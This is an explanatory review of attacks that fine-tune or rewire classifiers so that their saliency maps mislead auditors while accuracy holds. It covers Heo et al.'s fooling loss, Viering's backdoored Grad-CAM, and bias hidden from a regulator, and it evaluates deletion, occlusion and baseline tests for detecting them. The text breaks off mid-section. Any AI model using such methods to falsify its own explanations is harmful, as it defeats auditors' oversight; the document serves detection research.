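# Can perturbation and retraining tests detect manipulated saliency maps?

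## How fine-tuning makes a saliency map misleading

A saliency map gives each part of a neural network's input a score meant to measure how much that part mattered to the output. For an image classifier, the parts are pixels or small patches, and the scores are usually shown as a heatmap over the image. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) ranks these maps among the most widely used tools for interpreting image classifiers. The desired property of a map is faithfulness, the degree to which it shows what the model's output depends on.

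People who check models look at saliency maps because accuracy figures alone cannot distinguish a real signal from a shortcut that happens to accompany it. On an ordinary model, the maps can reveal such a shortcut quite well. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a classifier that learned to rely on a marker planted in one corner of its training images. On marked images, the highest point of a simple gradient map fell in that corner 96% of the time, and that of a map from another method, Grad-CAM, fell there every time.

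In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) took trained image classifiers and trained them a little further (fine-tuning) until the saliency maps pointed to the wrong parts of the image while the predictions stayed almost the same. A network altered in this way is called a fooling model. An auditor, who tests the model and does not trust its provider, cannot detect the manipulation from the model's accuracy and needs other evidence that the maps mislead.

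### Three kinds of map

The simplest kind of saliency map is the input gradient. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed a map for a given image and class from the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. A large derivative means that a tiny change to the pixel would move the score a lot. These maps tend to be noisy.

Grad-CAM works further inside the network. A convolutional network passes an image through layers of filters, and each filter produces a coarse grid of activations, its feature map. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps A_k of the last such layer and gives each one a weight α_k, the gradient of the class score with respect to that feature map, averaged over all positions. It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative values to zero:

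map = ReLU( Σ_k α_k A_k )

A feature map that strongly influences the score contributes more to the saliency map. The saliency map is coarse, with only 14 by 14 cells in one common network.

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from the output score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a portion. The portions in each layer add up to the score, a rule that *What is relevant in a text document?* calls the conservation principle. A negative portion marks evidence against the class.

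### The attack

Heo and colleagues motivate the attack with a hypothetical regulator who checks the accuracy and fairness of an income-prediction network that a company wants to deploy. The regulator measures accuracy on a held-out test set and judges fairness by which features get high scores in the saliency map. Heo and colleagues trained such a classifier on a public income dataset, and its LRP map gave high scores to race and sex. They then fine-tuned it until those two scores vanished from the map, with essentially no change in accuracy. In the regulator scenario, the developer has hidden the bias without removing it. They report no separate check that this classifier stayed biased, though deletion curves for one of their image networks support the view that fine-tuning hides which features a network relies on without changing that reliance.

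The fine-tuning minimises a sum of two terms:

L = L_C + λ L_F

L_C is the ordinary classification loss, which rises when the network misclassifies training images. L_F measures how far the saliency maps are from the ones the attacker wants, and λ sets how much accuracy the attacker will give up to get them. The attacker can train on both terms because a saliency map is a differentiable function of the network's weights. Training software can calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the map, as it does for the predictions, and adjust the weights to lower both terms. The attacker needs the weights and some training images, but not the images on which the auditor will later draw maps.

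The rest of the attack depends on the choice of L_F. Heo and colleagues call three versions passive because they are meant only to make the map uninformative. Location fooling pulls every map towards a mask that equals 1 in a frame around the edge of the image and 0 inside it, and L_F is the mean squared difference between the map and this mask. Top-k fooling suppresses the pixels that ranked in the top k per cent of the original model's map, so L_F is the sum of their absolute scores. Centre-mass fooling pushes the map's centre of gravity away from its original position, so L_F is minus the distance between the original and new positions.

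The active version fine-tunes the network so that its map highlights a specific wrong object. Heo and colleagues built 1,300 composite pictures, each with elephants and fire engines in different quarters. L_F was the squared distance between the new map for "elephant" and the old map for "fire engine", plus the same distance with the classes swapped. A network that minimises L_F still recognises the elephant, but its map for "elephant" highlights the fire engine.

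### How well it worked

Heo and colleagues attacked VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, three standard convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They report a fooling success rate, the share of test images on which the map came close enough to the attacker's goal, meaning that a distance measure fell inside a fixed interval. They chose the intervals by watching the maps change during training and deciding when the maps looked fooled. The rates are a reasonable guide to whether an attack worked, but it makes little sense to compare a location rate with a top-k rate.

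In the table, the first number in each cell is the attack's success rate as a percentage, measured on the kind of map it targeted. The number after the slash is top-1 accuracy, the percentage of ImageNet validation images whose correct class the network ranks first. Active fooling has two success rates, for elephant and fire engine.

| Attack and targeted map | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
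| None (original model) | – / 72.4 | – / 76.1 | – / 74.4 |
| Location, LRP | 87.5 / 71.8 | 83.2 / 73.0 | 26.6 / 72.5 |
| Location, Grad-CAM | 89.2 / 71.5 | 97.3 / 74.2 | 81.8 / 73.7 |
| Top-k, LRP | 96.3 / 71.6 | 61.5 / 73.7 | 53.8 / 72.3 |
| Top-k, Grad-CAM | 96.0 / 72.1 | 99.9 / 74.7 | 98.3 / 73.1 |
| Centre-mass, LRP | 99.9 / 70.4 | 63.3 / 73.4 | 51.9 / 72.8 |
| Centre-mass, Grad-CAM | 81.0 / 70.6 | 67.3 / 74.7 | 72.7 / 72.4 |
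| Active, LRP | 94.5, 95.0 / 71.3 | 34.0, 31.5 / 74.7 | 0.0, 0.0 / 71.9 |
| Active, Grad-CAM | 1.0, 70.0 / 71.2 | 76.0, 87.5 / 75.9 | 4.0, 0.0 / 71.7 |

Passive fooling succeeded on more than half the images in every case but one. Active fooling was much less consistent. It worked on VGG19 with LRP, worked fairly well on ResNet50 with Grad-CAM, and failed by this measure on DenseNet121. However, Heo and colleagues point to individual DenseNet121 maps that did become misleading, and they suspect their threshold was too strict.

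The reported drop in accuracy is around two points for top-1 and one point for top-5 (how often the correct class is among the network's five best guesses). The largest top-1 drop in the table is 3.1 points, for ResNet50 under location fooling. Predictions can also change without affecting overall accuracy, because errors can move from one class to another. After active fooling with LRP, VGG19's accuracy on fire engines fell from 94% to 78%. That is a difference of only eight photographs out of 50, so it may be noise, but accuracy over the whole dataset would hide this kind of change in a single class.

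Fine-tuning a network to mislead one kind of map often makes other kinds misleading too, but the effect is uneven. When centre-mass fooling targeted LRP, it also shifted the Grad-CAM maps past the threshold on 50 to 67% of images, depending on the network. When location fooling targeted Grad-CAM, no more than 6% of LRP maps met the criterion on any of the three networks. An auditor might therefore check whether several kinds of map disagree, though a provider who expects this can presumably include several kinds in L_F.

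Heo and colleagues also tried to undo the manipulation by adding random noise to the weights of a manipulated ResNet50. Its accuracy declined much as the original network's did, but its saliency maps remained misleading.

### Why the predictions survive

Training determines a network's outputs on inputs that resemble the training data, which make up the data manifold. A gradient also depends on how the output would change after a small step in any direction, and most steps lead off the manifold. For example, brightening a single pixel of a photograph produces an image that is not quite like anything a camera produces. Two networks can therefore agree on every realistic image but have very different gradients at those images. This allows fine-tuning to change the gradients while L_C keeps the outputs the same.

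Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, reached a similar result by modifying a network by hand, without fine-tuning. They added a filter to the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 and set it to output the same large constant at every position for every image. The next layer multiplies this constant by large weights and then subtracts the known total, so the class scores stay the same. But the gradient of the score with respect to the extra feature map is huge, because it measures how the score would respond if the map changed, even though the map never does. Grad-CAM therefore gives the map an enormous weight, and the heatmap shows whatever the filter contains.

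In another version the filter held a drawing of a smiley, which then appeared as the explanation for every image. Accuracy on ImageNet was 71.59% before and after. The most troublesome variant contains a backdoor that leaves the normal, correct map in place unless a particular sticker appears in the picture, in which case the map highlights the sticker. Viering and colleagues concede that most of their changes alter the architecture, so anyone who reads the code or plots the network will probably notice. Heo's fine-tuned networks lack this clue because they keep the original architecture.

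How hard the attack is depends on what the map averages over. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages their input-gradient maps. When Heo and colleagues tried location fooling on VGG19, the SmoothGrad maps did not look convincingly fooled until top-5 accuracy had fallen by about ten points. Fine-tuning can change the gradient at one point with little effect on the network's predictions, but changing it across a whole neighbourhood starts to alter them. The result suggests that manipulating an averaged map sacrifices more accuracy, but how much more is unclear, because the test covered one network and one form of fooling, judged by eye.

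Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, found another weakness in Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient of a single class score. A classifier turns its class scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same amount to every score therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged but can greatly change the gradient of each score. Their variant instead uses the gradient of one class's score minus the average of the others. They fine-tuned four networks for one epoch each, about five hours on a single graphics card, to make the maps highlight the image border. The mean squared change in ordinary Grad-CAM maps, on a scale from 0 to 1, was between 0.10 and 0.25. For the new variant it was 0.04 to 0.06 on three networks, but on ConvNeXt, the most modern of the four, the variant was no improvement, at 0.12 against Grad-CAM's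 0.11. An informed attacker would also target the new variant itself, which this fine-tuning does not seem to have done.

In the same work, Piland and colleagues trained networks to tell real irises from fakes such as printed photographs and patterned contact lenses. Networks that learned to produce saliency maps concentrated along the border reached 97.7% accuracy, compared with 97.2% for networks trained to match regions human experts had marked.

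The same fine-tuning method can also falsify other kinds of explanation. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, used it to falsify pictures of what individual neurons respond to, and then the small subnetworks, called circuits, that researchers extract from vision models.

### Altering the model and altering the input

Many related papers study attacks that change the input rather than the model. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) formally distinguishes these attacks from model manipulation, where f is the model and g(f, x) is its explanation of input x. An input attack replaces x with a near-identical x′ such that f(x′) ≈ f(x) but g(f, x′) differs from g(f, x). Model manipulation replaces f with f′ such that, for every x in the data, f′(x) ≈ f(x) but g(f′, x) differs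 from g(f, x).

In an input attack, the provider may be honest, and an auditor who draws maps on fresh images will get sound ones. Fresh images do not help with a fooling model, because the provider has fine-tuned the model itself to produce misleading maps.

Input attacks still work on widely used models. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) attacked CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. They altered a limited number of pixels to move the saliency map, for example from a bench to the background. Across three datasets and three model sizes, no probability changed by more than 0.004. The overlap between the highest-scoring patches before and after the attack ranged from 0.45 to 0.87, where 1 would mean no change. The maps moved a lot on some datasets but rather little on Flickr30k. In *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio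 Models*, Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026) similarly attacked detectors of synthetic music, using noise shaped to stay below the threshold of hearing. Grad-CAM and LRP maps shifted while the verdicts stayed the same. One transformer (AST) was the easiest detector to manipulate, and another (SpecTTTra) was the hardest.

Both results show that saliency maps can still misrepresent how a model makes its predictions, as they could in 2019, but they don't establish whether a perturbation or retraining test would detect a model fine-tuned to produce misleading maps.

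### What an auditor might want to know

"Is this map trustworthy?" runs together three questions that a test might answer:

1. Is the map wrong about this model?
2. Did somebody alter the model on purpose?
3. Does the model use a forbidden feature, such as race?

A saliency map can be wrong even when nobody has tampered with the model. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) scored each image patch by how well its internal representation matched the name of the object in the picture, the same method Babadi and Karimipour used to draw their maps. The object's patches outscored the background in 98% of images for ViT-B/16, a standard classifier, but in only 2% for an untampered CLIP model of the same size. Someone who treated the highest-scoring patches as the evidence CLIP uses would conclude that it recognises objects by their background.

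A tampered network can still produce correct maps. Viering's backdoored network does so for every picture without the sticker. A model can also use a forbidden feature and have a map that shows it, as Heo's income classifier did before it was fine-tuned.

A regulator mostly cares about the forbidden feature, and may be able to investigate it without a saliency map by changing only the entry for race in a record and seeing whether the predicted income changes. Heo and colleagues write that their regulator cannot detect the bias without the original model or the training data. That seems too strong for a table with a race column, but it is closer to the truth for photographs, where nobody can remove a single feature as cleanly.

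What an auditor can do depends on their access. At minimum, they can send queries and read the outputs. This is a weak position if the provider also supplies the explanations. Baniecki and Biecek cite experiments in which users needed an impractically large number of queries to notice that a remote service was concealing the reasons for its outputs. An auditor with the weights can compute any kind of map independently and inspect the architecture, which would expose most of Viering's constructions. With the training data, an auditor can train a fresh model for comparison. The model from before the fine-tuning would be the most useful, but a dishonest provider has a strong reason to withhold it. The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a proof that an unfair model can pass as fair, even when its predictions are public, if the auditor relies on explanations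 and never inspects the model itself.

Researchers have proposed or borrowed four tests for detecting manipulated saliency maps. Deletion and insertion curves track the model's score as the auditor removes parts of an input, highest-ranked first, or adds them in the same order to a blank or blurred input. The occlusion check dates back to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013). It hides one part of the input at a time and measures the change in output, without using the saliency map. Remove and retrain, or ROAR, deletes the top-ranked parts of every input in the dataset, trains a new model on what remains and measures the loss of accuracy. The fourth test compares the suspect network or its maps with a reference model that the auditor assumes is normal.

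Occlusion checks need only queries to the model, and deletion curves also need the map. But both must fill in the part of the picture they remove. Whether they use black, a mean colour or a blur, the masked picture usually lies off the data manifold, where a model may behave differently and may even be designed to. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises a 2020 attack by Slack and colleagues on LIME and SHAP, which explain a prediction by querying the model on altered copies of the input. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognise such copies. Their classifier discriminated by race on real records but switched to a harmless rule on the altered copies, so the explanations did not reveal the discrimination.

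## Deletion and insertion curves on a fooled network

A deletion curve tracks a model's score as parts of an image are removed, starting with those the saliency map ranks highest. If the ranking is correct, the score should fall fast. The test needs neither the original network nor the training data. Heo and colleagues ran it on one of their fooled networks, and the fooled map did worse than a random ranking. But maps from untampered networks sometimes do no better than random, depending on what replaces the removed parts.

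### How to draw the curves

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, worked out the procedure for colour photographs. The auditor divides the image into regions and sorts them by saliency, highest first. The network's score for its predicted class on the intact image is f(x_0). The auditor replaces the top region with some infill, such as black or random noise, and records the new score, f(x_1). The second region goes next, with the first still covered, which gives f(x_2), and so on for L steps. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average drop in score:

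AOPC = (1/(L+1)) Σ_{k=0}^{L} [ f(x_0) − f(x_k) ]

The auditor then averages this over all the test images. A high AOPC means the score fell early, as it should if the map put the important regions first.

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) added the insertion curve. They start from a heavily blurred copy of the image, and with a good map the score rises quickly as they restore the original regions. They report the area under each curve, where lower is better for deletion and higher is better for insertion. They tested maps this way because comparison with human judgement can penalise a correct map. If a network recognises cars by the road beneath them, a faithful map highlights the road, but it fails a test that rewards highlighting the car.

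### A worked example

Suppose a network gives an image a score of 0.9, which falls to 0.1 when the whole image is deleted. Region A contributes 0.5 of the difference, B 0.2, C 0.08 and D 0.02.

| Order of removal | Score after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 removals | AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.90, 0.40, 0.20, 0.12, 0.10 | 0.556 |
| B, C, A, D | 0.90, 0.70, 0.62, 0.12, 0.10 | 0.412 |
| Random (average) | 0.90, 0.70, 0.50, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.400 |
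| D, C, B, A | 0.90, 0.88, 0.80, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.244 |

Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) prove in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* that the correct order gets the highest AOPC and its reverse the lowest in any additive model. In such a model, each part contributes a fixed amount whatever happens to the others. They also prove that the curves for random orders in an additive model average to a straight line from the first score to the last.

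The order B, C, A, D is the worrying one because it beats random order even though it puts the most important region third. Anyone who looks only at the top half of the map will miss the source of more than half the evidence. The order still beats random because the other three regions are in the right order. Heo's income classifier may be a similar case. Its fine-tuning targeted only race and sex, and if the other features kept a sensible order, a deletion curve could look good.

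Stopping early makes the test stricter about the highest-ranked regions. After two removals, the order B, C, A, D has an average drop of 0.16, compared with 0.20 for random order and 0.40 for the correct one, so it now fails. Another option is to remove the lowest-ranked regions first. Removing the bottom two should cause only a small drop. The drop is 0.10 under the correct order but 0.52 under B, C, A, D, because A is one of the two regions removed. An auditor who suspects that an important region has been hidden should probably check the lowest-ranked regions first.

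Both curves use only the ranking of the regions. A map that scored the four regions 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24 would get the full 0.556, even though its scores would imply that the regions matter about equally.

Real networks don't just add up their evidence. Suppose that A and B are interchangeable, like the two headlights of a car, and the score falls by 0.7 only when both are gone. Random order now gives an average AOPC of 0.283. If the network instead needs A and B together, so that removing either one lowers the score by the full 0.7, the random average is 0.517. The score goes from 0.9 to 0.1 in both cases, but an AOPC of 0.4 is above the random average on the first network and below it on the second. An auditor therefore has to measure the random baseline on the suspect network.

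In the additive case, the insertion curve is the deletion curve upside down, so it adds no information. With the interchangeable pair, the two curves can favor different orders. The order A, C, B, D has a much lower AOPC than A, B, C, D (0.332 against 0.456), but its insertion curve is slightly better (an average score of 0.712 against 0.696) because restoring B gains nothing once A is back. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that reversals like this occur between each pair of three common faithfulness measures. They argue that an auditor has to justify the choice of measure by what the explanation is meant to show and what people will use it for. If the worry is a hidden feature, the explanation presumably needs to show that no important feature ranks low.

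### The test on DenseNet121

Heo and colleagues plotted deletion curves for DenseNet121 after top-k fooling of its Grad-CAM maps. This attack lowers the scores that were highest in the original map. Using 10,000 validation images, they tested both the original and the fooled network while removing pixels in three orders: by the original network's map, by the fooled network's map, and at random.

With pixels ranked by the original map, the two networks gave almost identical curves. With pixels ranked by the fooled map, both networks' curves lay well below those, and below the curves for random order. The pixels that the fooled map ranked highest therefore affected the fooled network's output less than randomly chosen pixels did.

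Heo and colleagues ran this experiment to answer the objection that fine-tuning might have changed what the network relies on, in which case the new map could accurately describe the changed network. The matching curves are good evidence that, at least on average, the regions that mattered to the original network still mattered to the fooled one.

They used their weight-noise test for detection and did not present the curves as a way to catch a fooling model. The test borrows from work on adversarial inputs (inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake), which a little added noise can expose. Because the noise left the maps misleading, they concluded that detecting or undoing the manipulation "would not be simple".

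That conclusion seems too pessimistic given the curves plotted just before it. Four of the six combinations of network and order require the original network or its map. An auditor could compute the other two, which test the fooled network under its own map and under random order. The map did worse than random order, so an auditor who had never seen the original network could have noticed that something was wrong with the map.

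Still, this result covers one network, one kind of map and one attack, and the test is unusually well suited to detecting that attack. Top-k fooling lowers the scores of the pixels that should be deleted first, so the resulting order is closer to D, C, B, A than to B, C, A, D. Maps from location fooling would probably score badly too when the subject is in the middle of the picture. Maps from active fooling might score even worse, since removing the fire engine first could make the network more confident about the elephant. Heo and colleagues drew no curves for either of these attacks. They also don't give the size of the gap in numbers or say what they used as infill.

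A provider who expected this test could instead fine-tune the model to push one feature down the ranking and keep the rest in place. The example suggests that this could be enough for the ranking to still do better than a random order. The provider could also use a model that recognises masked inputs and behaves differently on them, which a later section discusses.

### False alarms on untampered networks

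Every infill has a drawback. Petsiuk and colleagues found that pasting an oval region onto a plain canvas may lead a classifier to label it a balloon, so they started insertion from a blurred image. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred patch contained. But Hama and colleagues point out that if that colour is black, replacing a region that was already black changes nothing, however much the region mattered.

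*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because it starts from the real photograph and stays fairly close to it for the first few steps, while insertion starts from an image that looks nothing like a photograph. It also notes that deletion favours maps with sharp peaks and insertion favours maps that are more spread out, so a coarse but correct map may do well on one and poorly on the other.

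Even a map from an untampered network can do worse than random order. Samek and colleagues tested input-gradient maps from a scene classifier on 5,040 photographs from each of two collections. They replaced 100 small squares per image, about 16% of its area, with random noise. The gradient maps beat random order, at least at first, on the collection the classifier had trained on, but did worse than random on the other. Samek and colleagues think the second set of photographs lay off the data manifold, where training had not properly shaped the gradients. LRP maps beat random order on both collections. An auditor who tested only gradient maps on only the second collection would have seen the same warning sign on this untampered network as on Heo's fooled one.

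Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much the results depend on the infill alone. They trained a classifier to sort breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, and tested several kinds of saliency map on 116 scans. They removed patches in steps of 5%, using four infills. The first two, black and white, were values far outside the range of any real scan. The third was the lowest intensity in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, is possible because the classifier is a transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and calculates how strongly each should influence the others. Masking sets a removed patch's influence to zero, so no substitute pixels are needed.

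The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. The last three rows are gradient-based methods related to Grad-CAM or adapted to transformers.

| Order of removal | Black | White | Scan's minimum | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
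| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black infill, no map is clearly better than random order, and HiResCAM is nominally worse. All four are clearly better with attention masking, even though the network and maps are the same. Black infill probably doesn't separate the maps from random order because a few black patches ruin the prediction wherever they fall. All the black-infill figures are close to one third, which is roughly what a three-class model would average if its predictions didn't depend on the scan. The classifier's accuracy was only 57%, so the exact numbers may not carry over to better models. But an auditor who used black infill and flagged every map that failed to beat random order would have flagged all four.

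He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, use the term random dominance for cases where removing random features lowers a model's score more than removing the features an explanation ranked highest. In one of their examples, removing the 20% of words that a gradient map ranked highest lowered a text classifier's score by 72%, while removing 20% of the words at random lowered it by 88%. They also compared ten explanation methods on image classifiers by removing the top 10% of features. On MNIST, a set of simple handwritten digits, the best methods clearly beat random removal. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, two sets of colour photographs, random removal beat most of the methods. A detector of unusual inputs flagged 64% of the altered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 10% of untouched ones.

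One response is to use a better infill. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) used inpainting, which extends the surrounding picture into the gap, because its classifier behaved unpredictably off the data manifold. Unlike a black fill, though, an inpainted region may still contain clues to what was there. Another response is to retrain the model on masked images so that they are no longer unusual to it, as remove-and-retrain benchmarks do.

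Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, propose replacing a removed region with the same region from an adversarial copy of the image, which avoids both constants and guesswork. They make each copy by nudging every pixel, over ten steps, in the direction that increases the model's error. The nudges are large enough that accuracy on the full copies would fall to about chance. They compared this infill with zeros and with interpolation from neighbouring pixels, using three image datasets and three convolutional networks.

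Their first measure resembles AOPC, but it uses accuracy instead of the score and scales the result so that the drop from replacing the whole image equals 1. Their second measure is the gap between the curve obtained by removing the highest-ranked regions first and the curve obtained by removing the lowest-ranked first. This gap should be zero for a random ranking.

| Infill | Drop, Grad-CAM | Drop, random | Gap, Grad-CAM | Gap, random |
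|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.762 | 0.763 | 0.555 | −0.001 |
| Interpolation | 0.800 | 0.535 | 0.596 | 0.022 |
| Adversarial copy | 0.724 | 0.527 | 0.533 | 0.000 |

When removed regions are filled with zeros, the ordinary deletion measure cannot distinguish Grad-CAM from a random ranking, but the gap between the curves for removing the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked regions first can. Zeros destroy accuracy so fast that a good ranking has little room to do better than a random one when the highest-ranked regions go first. Removing the lowest-ranked regions first still leaves the prediction largely intact if the map is good. Running the curve in both directions therefore takes little compute as a precaution, and it also detects maps of the B, C, A, D kind more readily.

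A meaningless map can score as somewhat faithful on this test. On brain recordings divided into time windows, random rankings had a gap of 0.126 with zero infill. The adversarial copy reduced the gap to 0.003.

The adversarial copy also has a weakness in audits, because it is computed from the suspect network's gradients, which fooling alters. Hsieh and colleagues tested only ordinary networks, so their results do not show whether fine-tuning could also corrupt the infill along with the map. Training a network to resist adversarial inputs does not guarantee protection against fooling either. When Heo and colleagues applied location fooling to a ResNet50 during such training, its Grad-CAM maps moved to the border while its accuracy on attacked images held up.

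He et al. test saliency maps without removing anything. They plant a backdoor by adding a white square to the corner of some training images and training the model to give those images a chosen label. As the model learns this, its confidence in the label rises, and a faithful map should put more of its top-ranked features on the square. The test score is the correlation between these two trends. In one example, a gradient map scored 0.979 and LIME 0.607. A second test keeps the backdoored model fixed and pastes in a growing portion of the square. In their example of this test, a gradient map scored −0.880, so the same kind of map can score very differently on the two tests. A third test uses no backdoor and checks whether the maps stabilize as the training loss does.

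These trend tests help researchers choose among explanation methods, but they are poorly suited to an audit. The third requires saved copies of the model from its original training, which the auditor would have to accept from the provider. The other two require the auditor to train the suspect model further, which may disturb the manipulation under investigation. Even a good result would show only that the map finds a feature the auditor has just planted, and the map could still hide one that was there before.

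### A threshold without the original model

An auditor who doesn't have the original network still has to decide how low an AOPC is too low, and a fixed cut-off is hard to defend. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) found that, on the same dataset, the highest AOPC any ranking could reach averaged 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first model and poor for the second.

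They show why with two linear models, each with four inputs and an output of 1. The first has weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has weights of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. An exactly correct map gets an AOPC of 0.75 on the first and 0.90 on the second (their formula divides by the number of inputs and omits the zero recorded before any input is removed). The second map scores higher only because its model relies on fewer inputs. A provider accused of manipulation because of a low AOPC could reasonably reply that its network relies on many inputs.

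Random order on the same network is a better baseline, because the network's peculiarities affect both curves. The auditor should use the same images and infill for both, and enough random orders to know how much the baseline varies. Heo's fooled DenseNet121 would fail this comparison, but so would the untampered scene classifier in Samek and colleagues' experiment, and the order B, C, A, D would pass. Doing worse than random order is therefore a good reason to distrust a map, but only weak evidence that someone manipulated it.

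Fooling one kind of map affects other kinds to different degrees, so the auditor can strengthen the case by drawing curves for several kinds on the suspect network. On the DenseNet121 that Heo and colleagues used for their curves, top-k fooling of Grad-CAM pushed only 1.9% of LRP maps past the threshold for successful fooling. The LRP maps probably still ranked the pixels fairly well, although they did not test this. If Grad-CAM does worse than random order and LRP does much better, an unsuitable infill is a less likely explanation, because it would have affected both.

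However, some difference between maps is normal. In the breast MRI study, with attention masking, HiResCAM's lead over random order was only slightly more than half of Grad-CAM's. A defensible finding would need a much larger difference, and it should hold for several infills and in both directions, on images similar to the training data. Even then, it would answer only the first of the auditor's three questions, whether the map is wrong about this model.

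Averages also hide rare failures. If a model's maps follow the correct order A, B, C, D on 99% of images and the exact reverse on the other 1%, the AOPC falls from 0.556 to 0.553, a change nobody would notice. A backdoor like Viering's, which misdirects the map only when a sticker is present, could cause this kind of failure. Looking at the lowest individual scores would help, provided the test set includes some of the affected images.

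Edin and colleagues propose a stricter test that still needs only the suspect model. They search for the removal orders that give the highest and lowest possible AOPC on each input, then rescale the map's score so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. In the four-region example, random order scores 0.50 and B, C, A, D scores 0.54. The rescaled score reveals the fault that the comparison with random order missed, because 0.54 is well below the achievable score of 1.

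Trying every order is possible only for the shortest inputs. Edin and colleagues therefore use beam search, which builds an order one part at a time and keeps only the few most promising candidates. Five candidates were enough on four of their five text datasets, but the fifth needed 1,000. For a Grad-CAM map of 14 by 14 cells, a search with five candidates would take roughly 190,000 queries per image. An auditor who has the weights could do this for a sample of images, but it would be expensive through a paid service and slow through a rate-limited one.

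This method does not supply a pass mark either, because maps from untampered networks also score below 1, by an amount that will vary with the network and the kind of map. The search may also find orders that score highly because they create bizarre patchworks, which confuse the network without removing much that it relies on. The method's advantage is that the best order it finds depends only on the network's outputs, so a provider cannot change that order by falsifying the gradients alone.

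## Occlusion checks that ignore the saliency map

An occlusion check gives the auditor a second map of an image to compare with the saliency map under test. Manipulation that changes only gradients should leave this second map mostly intact. But occlusion can miss features that substitute for each other, and on ordinary images it cannot detect a model whose saliency maps are wrong only when a trigger is present.

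### How to run the check

The auditor divides the image x into patches and queries the model once on the intact image. They then replace patch i with some infill to get x_i, query the model again, and restore the patch before moving on to the next. If f is the score of the predicted class, the occlusion score of patch i is

o_i = f(x) − f(x_i)

A large positive value means the patch supported the prediction, and a negative value means it counted against the prediction. To compare the two maps, the auditor averages the saliency map within each patch. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so the auditor does the same to the occlusion scores when checking a Grad-CAM map. The auditor can then calculate a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, or count how many patches appear in the top k of both maps.

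In the additive example from the previous section, hiding the regions one at a time recovers each region's contribution exactly. The order B, C, A, D did better than random on the deletion curve, but an auditor who compares it with these contributions immediately sees that it ranks region A, which has the largest effect, third. The rank correlation between the order and the contributions is 0.4.

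On a bigger map, a single summary number can hide the same fault. If a 196-cell map is correct except that the most important cell is ranked last, its rank correlation with the correct order is still 0.97. So the auditor should also look for cells with a high occlusion score but a low rank on the map.

A deletion curve tests features only in the order the map ranks them. The feature ranked last is removed last, when the score may already have collapsed, so its own effect is hard to see. Occlusion tests every part against the intact image, so a provider cannot falsify the map to influence which parts are tested.

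An occlusion check queries the model once per patch and once for the intact image. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels needs 197 queries with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which match the cells of a 14 by 14 Grad-CAM map. Overlapping the patches by half raises this to 730, and hiding single pixels would take about 50,000. A deletion curve with 100 steps needs 101 queries, or about 1,100 with ten random orders for comparison.

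### Why large changes can expose a false gradient

A gradient measures the response to a tiny change, so a function can have a large gradient without rising far. Viering and colleagues used this in a version of their attack that makes Grad-CAM maps vary from image to image, so that they look more plausible than a fixed drawing. They added a branch to the network that outputs a sawtooth function, which climbs with a slope of 100 but drops back to zero whenever it reaches 0.01. Grad-CAM uses the slope, so the map shows whatever pattern the attacker has put in an extra feature map.

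For any given input, masked or not, the branch adds the same amount, never more than 0.01, to every class score. Occlusion scores can therefore change by at most 0.01, and an occlusion map drawn from the softmax probabilities would not change at all. Viering and colleagues did not run this check, but the result follows from their construction.

Fine-tuned networks have no such guarantee. But in Heo's deletion curves, the fooled DenseNet121 responded to masked images much as the original did. An occlusion map of the fooled network would probably still have shown the regions that mattered, although Heo and colleagues did not make one.

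### A language model with misleading gradients

Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, hid a small second network inside a text classifier. This "facade" network, g, has large gradients on words the attacker chooses but gives every class about the same probability. The merged model adds its output to that of the original:

f_merged(x) = f_original(x) + g(x)

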